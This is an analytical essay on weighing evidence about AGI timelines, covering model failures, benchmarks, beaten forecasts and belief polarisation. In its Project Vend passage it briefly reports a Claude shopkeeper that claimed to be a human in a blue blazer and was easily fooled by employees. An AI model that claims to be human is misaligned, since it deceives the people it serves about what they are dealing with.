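In this example, models fail about one and a half times as often under the long hypothesis. But the public learns only that somebody found a failure, which is almost equally likely under both hypotheses. A month in which a billion people found no embarrassing failures would be much more informative. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.05/0.01, or 5, which would raise the probability of the short hypothesis from 30% to 68%.

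### What makes a failure diagnostic

A failure can still be good evidence for long timelines if it has most of these features:

- It is systematic, so the model fails at most tasks of that kind and not only at one wording that somebody found after a hundred attempts.
- It persists across several generations of models, although companies have tried to fix it.
- It blocks work that AGI would have to do.
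- Only people who expect long timelines predicted it beforehand.

A weakness that persists across generations of models can greatly lower the probability of short timelines. Suppose each new generation has a 50% chance of removing a particular weakness if timelines are short and a 25% chance if they are long. The weakness then has a 12.5% chance of surviving three generations under the short hypothesis and a 42% chance under the long one. The likelihood ratio is 0.3, which lowers a 30% probability of short timelines to 11%.

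A weakness that survives three generations of models is evidence for the long hypothesis only if someone named it in advance. If critics start with 50 weaknesses and later cite whichever ones remain, the chance that at least one survives that long is over 99% even under the short hypothesis.

### Puzzles, a shop and two research papers

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. The researchers made the puzzles harder by adding disks or other pieces. Ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Many readers took this as proof that the models don't really reason.

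A rebuttal soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that some of the puzzles had no solution, that others needed longer answers than the models could write, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 13 take 8,191. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 13-disk puzzle about three times in 10,000. Its success rate on whole puzzles would collapse even though it reasoned equally well at every step.

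The result still has some value despite the rebuttal, since AGI would have to carry out long procedures without making errors that ruin them. But a model can write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, so AGI would hardly need to solve it by hand. A ratio of about 0.95 seems enough.

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, setting prices and ordering stock. This is a better test because running a shop is real work. The model lost money, sold tungsten cubes far below cost and for a while claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* reports that Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions about the future economy from one example.

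Some of these failures went away within months. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, in which weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had also given the shopkeeper better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, so the newer models don't account for all of the improvement.

The shopkeeper was still gullible. It was willing to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. An employee also persuaded it that a colleague had been elected chief executive of the business. Anthropic suspects that such mistakes come from training the model to be helpful, so different training might remove them. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 also had no reason to think the models of 2025 would be hard to fool, so the ratio is again only slightly below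 1.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a more serious failure from 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' writers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped these after testing them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When their own reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats.

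AGI would have to do this kind of work, and people with long timelines had predicted that AI would lack judgment. But the study covers only two papers and one generation of models, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. If the probability of such a result were 75% under the short hypothesis and 88% under the long one, the likelihood ratio would be 0.85, which would lower a 30% probability of the short hypothesis to 27%.

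### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released the third version of its test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. The test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.5%.

That failure seemed to have nearly every feature of a diagnostic one. It affected all the leading models, AGI would certainly have to cope with unfamiliar situations, and François Chollet and others had long predicted gaps of this kind. But nobody could know yet whether the failure would persist.

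The best score on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, reached 30% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness in September, so these figures are comparable. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The gap between Astra's scores shows how much the harness matters, not progress over time.

The low score at launch was weak evidence because the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so a score near zero was almost certain under both hypotheses. The speed of the rise is more informative, but the earlier versions had made a fast rise less surprising. Models took more than four years to pass 75% on the first version, but less than a year on the second. A forecaster who knew this might have given a score above 50% within six months a likelihood of 45%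 under the short hypothesis and 35% under the long one. The ratio is 1.3, which raises a 30% probability of the short hypothesis to 36%. If the best score had stayed below 10% for two years, with likelihoods of 10% and 30%, the ratio would have been 0.33.

### The argument from missing ideas

A series of beaten tests doesn't answer the most careful case for taking failures seriously, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made in his 2025 debate with Abram Demski. It has four steps:

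1. General intelligence probably depends on several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested whole lifetimes of behaviour, whereas AI training mostly rewards success on short tasks.
2. A computer program won't contain these ideas by accident, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge.
3. The performance of current models is not strong evidence that researchers have found most of the ideas. Models do badly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than people do. A person who knew everything a model knows could also do much more with it.
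4. Without such evidence, a forecaster should spread the date of AGI over a long period.

Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' current kind of research would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%.

He also thinks people learned only half of what they should have from the models' successes. When a program first held a fluent conversation, they rightly concluded that it was more generally intelligent than they had expected, but they should also have concluded that conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. This second conclusion makes fluent conversation more probable under the long hypothesis, which moves its likelihood ratio closer to 1.

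Demski agreed that the weaknesses were real and that they would suggest longer timelines if they lasted. He doubted that they were fundamental, partly because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. Entrants reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a result that his earlier view of language models had ruled out. Benson-Tilsen objected that this was far below the level of current models. Demski replied that the entrants had small budgets, and that larger models generally learn more from the same data.

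An audience member at an earlier live debate had compared fixing one weakness after another to whack-a-mole, in which there is always another mole. Demski answered that researchers trying to make AI more capable can miss as often as they like and try again. He also thought that models might not need much creativity. A system that could find every published idea about AI, combine them and quickly turn them into working code might speed up human researchers enough for them to discover the rest. He worried that critics would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't do yet.

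At the end, Demski said his probability of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) before 2030 had fallen from 50% to about 30%. He had reconsidered arguments, and nothing new had happened, so the implied likelihood ratio of 0.43 can't be assigned to any failure. He also admitted at the start that his timelines depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently.

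### The debate and the mathematics of 2026

Demski described a failure in 2025 that had persisted across several generations of models. When he asked models to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, often assuming the conclusion, and in newer models the error was only harder to find. He blamed training that rewards models for giving people what they ask for. If the cause is instead that models can't apply what they know to new cases, the failure would support Benson-Tilsen's view.

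The results of November 2026 favour Demski's explanation. Claude supplied a decisive step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Zvi reports that Anthropic has also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. OpenAI claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But part of the improvement came from outside the models, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects any proof that assumes its conclusion.

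Benson-Tilsen's own predictions are harder to score. He expected that in the next few years language models probably would not:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians,
- do insightful science on their own, or
- match the performance of 2025's models with 300 times less training data (he later considered making this 1,000 or 3,000 times).

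A proof of an old conjecture is not a new concept, and Levent Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs also don't show how much data a model needs. But according to Zvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This should make it easier for mathematicians to search it for ideas they want to reuse. If they find several, that would be direct evidence against the prediction about concepts.

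The proof should still weaken the missing-ideas theory more than long timelines in general. Suppose the theory makes up half of the long hypothesis, and the probability of such a proof in 2026 was 0.3% under the theory and 1.5% under the other long pathways. The average is 0.9%, the figure used earlier for the long hypothesis. After the proof, the theory's share of the long hypothesis falls from 50% to 17%. Benson-Tilsen could reasonably dispute the 0.3%, because he never predicted that models would fail to prove famous conjectures.

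### Benchmarks and real work

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) argues that models are far worse at the work inside AI companies than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests and broken tools.

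Readers can check part of this against the figures OpenAI published that month. The two lower rows of the table come from a rough calculation that fits a standard S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
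| Implied time horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's claim that the gap is growing rapidly therefore depends on the success rate he chose. He has a good reason for choosing 80%, since people can't hand over work to a system that fails half the time. Marcus makes the same objection to METR's 50% chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. But the 80% figures in the table are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than two hours, so they are much less certain than the 50% figures.

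OpenAI's data have other weaknesses. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, with 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

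Some gap between benchmark and real-world performance is likely under either hypothesis. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, the tasks involve no other people, resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people in a real workplace may not know what needs doing, or may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

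The two kinds of figures also measure human time differently. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. At one doubling every four months, AI would close a threefold gap in about seven months and a 33-fold gap in about 20. A constant gap would therefore delay AGI by less than two years, and only a growing gap would favour much longer timelines.

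Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the argument. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to support the view that AI is a normal technology, while Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relies on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Zvi also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the companies' unreleased models are better than the public ones. This doesn't explain Naam's gap, because OpenAI's figures come from inside the company.

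Naam and METR could both be right. An agent that completes a third of its long tasks still saves a researcher time if its failures are quick to spot. In an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

A forecaster estimating a ratio should consider how the gap between benchmarks and real work might have changed during 2026. These likelihoods are invented.

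| Change in the gap | If short | If long | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed | 35% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Stayed about the same | 35% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Widened | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |

Suppose mixed data like OpenAI's have a probability of 80% if the gap really widened, 50% if it stayed the same and 20% if it narrowed. Their probability is then 49% under the short hypothesis and 59% under the long one, a likelihood ratio of 0.82, which lowers a 30% probability of short timelines to 26%. The forecaster shouldn't multiply this ratio by the full 0.85 for the rejected research papers, because poor judgment contributed to both results.

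The best evidence from the next few model generations could also come from judgment. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack "research taste". Those who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. When discussing GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea had started to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. If they give the same answer after several more generations, while agents' success on long tasks keeps rising, poor research judgment will have become a diagnostic failure.

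## Forecasts that AI progress has beaten

People who expect short timelines often point to forecasts that turned out too low. If well-informed people keep expecting slower progress than happens, they may also be expecting AGI too late. But a forecast can be too low because progress was fast or because the forecaster habitually guesses low, which doesn't affect when AGI arrives.

### Exams, code and mathematics

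In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to run a contest on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
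|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, and the MATH score nearly reached their forecast for 2025. But the MATH miss depended on one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. A group of experienced forecasters whom Steinhardt paid separately was also surprised, having given a score that high only about a 25% chance even by 2026.

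Steinhardt had also expected slow progress, so he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The public forecasts on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low, although its forecasters had an extra month and Steinhardt had publicly called their median too low.

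A larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares these forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
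|---|---|---|
| Achieved score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Achieved score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Achieved score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The institute has since set up a regular panel of forecasters. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

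A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and if companies tested ten such models independently, the chance that at least one did so would be nearly 40%. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight of the 15 problems, which luck can't plausibly explain.

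Benjamin Todd, who took part in the panel, had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. The best score was 94% by that September. (Epoch AI's corrections to the problems may account for some of the gap.)

Forecasts about open problems in mathematics did worse still. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the annual chance is constant. OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within a year, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

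Forecasters may even have underestimated AI at forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in February 2026 that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on its ForecastBench test by 2028. Later that year, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a probable tie. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores all come from one exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but a forecaster shouldn't count this forecast as beaten until people and AI systems have answered the same new questions.

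### Forecasts that ran too fast

The best-documented forecast that AI progress has fallen short of is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

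The average hides large differences:

- The scenario had the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's model, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error.

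The grade also depends on how the project combines the predictions. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, but seven are about computing power, so the project prefers to average by category. The worst grade was 17%, for how much AI speeds up AI research. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts, which had discussed the grades, attributes the low grade mostly to the project's correction of the scenario's starting point.

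In August 2026 the project raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may have come from dropping the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench. Revenue was far ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

A scenario that runs too fast can still be evidence for short timelines. When the project published its first grades, it calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superhuman AI would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, still before the cut-off for the short hypothesis. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster had assigned these invented likelihoods:

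| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | If short | If long | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 35% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 50% to 90% | 45% | 35% | 1.3 |
| Above 90% | 20% | 5% | 4 |

A grade of 65% would then raise a 30% probability of short timelines to 36%. Adding this to updates already made on the same revenue figures and time horizons would count that evidence twice.

In November 2025, after one of the *AI 2027* scenario's creators had moved his forecast later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The slower progress was good evidence against AGI in 2027 but weak evidence against AGI in 2029 or 2030, because progress would also have been behind the scenario by late 2025 if AGI were coming in 2029. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described its creators' most likely outcome,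 which was earlier than their median forecast.

Other forecasts of fast progress have mixed records. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of the series' major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a prediction that an open model as good as o3 would run in 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. DeepSeek released such a model in the fourth quarter. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were also only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

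### Fast progress or biased forecasters

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a beaten forecast should count. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often things happen. Suppose results clearly beat such a forecaster's expectations with probability 0.6 if timelines are short and 0.3 if they are long. Suppose also that results beat the expectations of a biased forecaster, who always expects too little, with probability 0.9 under either hypothesis.

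If the forecaster is certainly calibrated, a miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2, which raises a 30% probability of short timelines to 46%. If there is an even chance that the forecaster is biased, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.75}{0.60} = 1.25$$

and the 30% rises only to 35%.

Five misses in a row by the same forecaster are weaker evidence for the short hypothesis than multiplying their likelihood ratios suggests, because bias becomes the obvious explanation. Five ratios of 1.25 multiply to 3.1, which would raise the 30% to 57%. But a calibrated forecaster has a 0.6⁵ chance of five straight misses under the short hypothesis, or about 8%, while a biased one has a 0.9⁵ chance, or 59%, under either hypothesis.

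| Straight misses by one forecaster | Probability of bias | Combined ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.25 | 35% |
| 2 | 83% | 1.30 | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 1.25 | 35% |
| 4 | 94% | 1.18 | 34% |
| 5 | 96% | 1.13 | 33% |

The combined ratio peaks at two misses and then falls, so the third miss is slight evidence for long timelines. After two misses, the forecaster is more likely to be calibrated if timelines are short than if they are long, and a calibrated forecaster is less likely than a biased one to miss again. Further misses would lower the ratio toward 1, but not below it, as the forecaster's bias became nearly certain.

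Five missed forecasts by different people are stronger evidence than five by one person if the forecasters' biases are independent. But forecasters often read the same sources and one another's reasoning, and when they share a bias, their misses are only slightly stronger evidence than one person's.

The forecasting record contains good evidence of bias. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be, so some participants couldn't express how uncertain they were. Todd names two mistakes of his own. In early 2025 he set many forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, in case progress slowed again. He also thought in percentage points, although an early rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would have made his forecasts too low even if AGI were fifty years away.

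Superforecasters may also have relied on the usually correct assumption that little will change. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Expecting little change works well for most such questions but badly for AI benchmarks.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by factors of 32 and 60. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI.

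### Near-term accuracy and long-run beliefs

It would help to know whether people who forecast AI progress well also tend to expect AGI early. The tournament's follow-up, which covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This does not show that accuracy is irrelevant. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Differences this small make any correlation with accuracy hard to detect. Also, only some of the questions were about AI, and a person can expect AGI soon and still think it safe.

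Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which, early in 2025, 421 people predicted benchmark scores and other results for the end of the year. They also predicted when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and half of them said by 2030. Those who gave later dates were slightly more accurate about 2025, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One year of good forecasts is therefore little reason to adopt the forecaster's timeline.

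### Whether the benchmark is about AGI

The connection is weak partly because people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what AGI requires. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. An important difference between them is how closely they think benchmarks track progress toward AGI. Someone with Erdil's view could have predicted every score correctly and would have no reason to shorten their timeline because other forecasters got the scores wrong.

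The tournament's own figures show how much can be lost between a benchmark and AGI. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. A person who trusted the groups equally would have started at 5%. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four AI results as independent, those results favour the experts by

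$$\frac{21.4}{9.3} \times \frac{25}{7.2} \times \frac{43.5}{20.1} \times \frac{8.6}{2.3} \approx 65$$

The results aren't independent, since mathematics is counted twice and the same models did well on several tests. But even a likelihood ratio of 65 between the groups raises the probability of AGI by 2030 only from 5% to just under 9%, a ratio of about 1.9 for AGI itself. More beaten benchmarks could raise it past 9% only if they also gave a reason to think the experts' view of AGI was wrong.

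Forecasts about famous proofs concern abilities closer to AGI. Todd gave only 7% partly because he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. AI crossed that gap sooner than he expected, which is better evidence for short timelines than another high score on FrontierMath, although the argument about checkable answers still applies.

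Forecasts of AGI can't be scored until AGI arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was right about the growth of computing power but put AGI about twenty years too late. Measurements support the judgment about computing power, but the twenty-year error is based on newer forecasts. A forecaster who counts it as a case of AI progress beating a forecast is using other people's move to earlier dates as evidence for making the same move.

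### Telling the two explanations apart

Forecasters who know they have been too low can correct for it, and their next forecasts are much more informative. Suppose the chance of bias falls to 20% after the correction. If results beat the forecaster again, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.66}{0.42} \approx 1.6$$

If they don't, the ratio is 0.34/0.58, or 0.59. A 30% probability of short timelines would therefore rise to 40% or fall to 20%.

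Most forecasters who corrected themselves were about right afterwards, as Steinhardt was in 2023. Todd's forecasts also became more accurate after he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025. This suggests bias explains much of the earlier record. It is less damaging to short timelines than the 0.59 implies, because these forecasters corrected themselves by predicting faster progress, and that progress happened. Someone who had already shortened their timeline when adopting the faster trend should reverse only part of that change.

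The AI Futures Project is the main exception. Its forecasters had already moved their dates earlier twice in 2026, but METR's November report on Anthropic still surprised even the boldest of them. Zvi asks what anyone expected METR to find, given what the AI companies had said about their own pace. If the evidence was already available, the August correction was incomplete and bias still explains part of the forecasters' error.

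A mechanical forecast avoids the problem, because nobody can adjust a formula fixed in advance when its result seems too extreme. In the tournament, extending the existing trend beat the individual forecasters. When AI results exceed people's forecasts but match the trend, they mostly show that people doubted the trend. Todd's account of 2025 and 2026 fits this, since progress stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Results well above a trend that someone wrote down beforehand would be much harder to attribute to forecasters' bias.

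The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey were not too low on every measure, which is evidence against a general habit of guessing low.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, best human experts near 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
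| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure that was several months old. But someone who knew the true figure of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would still have predicted only $19 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

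If AI had beaten only the benchmark forecasts, companies might just have become good at training for tests. The revenue is evidence that the progress is useful outside benchmarks, since customers have less reason to pay for a test score. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because AI that writes software well and does little else could also earn a lot. Forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now have been right. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real research tasks is another reason for caution.

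Underestimates of AI progress would therefore be most informative for work that AI still does poorly. Forecasters who have already corrected for past errors could predict how often agents will choose a good research direction, or how many occupations will employ far fewer people because of AI. If results beat those predictions by a wide margin for several years, neither forecasters' habitual caution nor training AI to do well on tests would explain the gap well.

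## Why the same release moves observers in opposite directions

After GPT-5's release, some people concluded that AI had stalled and others that it was still on trend, although both groups could read the same test results. Observers can reason well and still disagree like this if they start with different priors over more than two hypotheses, give the release different likelihoods, or hold different beliefs about the source of the news. Motivated or careless reasoning can also divide them, and it is the only one of these causes that is an error.

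### Different priors over three hypotheses

Two observers who consider only the short and long hypotheses and agree on both likelihoods always move in the same direction, because each multiplies their odds by the same ratio. They can move in opposite directions once they include the middle hypothesis, that AGI arrives between 2031 and 2040.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two observers see another year of steady progress. They agree that its probability was 20% if AGI arrives by 2030, because arriving that soon would probably take faster progress. They also agree on 60% if AGI arrives between 2031 and 2040, and on 20% if it arrives later or never, because progress would probably have slowed. One observer expects AGI early and gives the three hypotheses 50%, 40% and 10%. For this observer, the total probability of steady progress was

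$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.36$$

Dividing each term by the total gives the new beliefs. The other observer expects AGI late and starts with the same numbers in reverse.

| | By 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of steady progress | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Early observer, before | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Early observer, after | 28% | 67% | 6% |
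| Late observer, before | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Late observer, after | 6% | 67% | 28% |

If each observer spreads the probability for the middle period evenly over its ten years, the early observer's median date moves later, from the end of 2030 to 2034, and the late observer's moves earlier, from the end of 2040 to 2037. The gap between the medians falls from ten years to just over three.

The two observers agree more than you would think from their medians. Both became less confident in AGI by 2030 and more confident in AGI by 2040, one going from 90% to 94% and the other from 50% to 72%. People who disagree about whether the year was good or bad news for timelines may therefore stop disagreeing once they both answer for a fixed date. The likelihood ratio for short versus long timelines is 20/20, or 1, even though both medians moved by more than three years.

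### Polarisation between careful reasoners

In true polarisation, observers end up farther apart than they started. This can also happen to people who agree on every likelihood.

Suppose a release has a probability of 40% if AGI arrives by 2030, 60% if it arrives between 2031 and 2040, and 20% if it arrives after 2040 or never. One observer thinks current methods will either reach AGI soon or stall, and gives the three hypotheses 55%, 5% and 40%. Another thinks steady progress will eventually reach AGI, and gives them 45%, 50% and 5%. After the release, the first observer's probability of AGI by 2030 rises from 55% to 67%, while the second's falls from 45% to 37%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 30.

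Both observers give the release a 40% probability if AGI arrives by 2030. If it doesn't, the observer who then expects a stall gives the release a 24% probability, and the one who then expects AGI in the 2030s gives it 56%. Since 40% is higher than 24% but lower than 56%, the release raises the first observer's probability of AGI by 2030 and lowers the second's.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) studied this problem in general in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. They used Bayesian networks, diagrams of how hypotheses and data depend on one another, with a probability attached to each link. Depending on those relationships, the same data should make two people with opposing beliefs both more confident in their own view, both less confident, or one more confident and the other less. Only the first outcome is polarisation, and in the third both people move toward the same answer.

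In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, the same researchers ran simulations and found polarisation "relatively common" among the models they considered. That result depends on which models they considered, so it doesn't show how many real disputes are rational. *Rational Irrationality* applies such networks to beliefs about climate change and suggests that fitting them to experimental data can help identify what makes people's beliefs diverge. A network with enough adjustable parameters could probably fit careless answers too, so a good fit shows only that the answers could have been rational.

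### Different likelihoods

People who weight the pathways to AGI differently will assign different likelihoods to the same release. The most detailed study of such differences, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, concerns the danger from AI rather than its arrival date. In April and May 2023, the study brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

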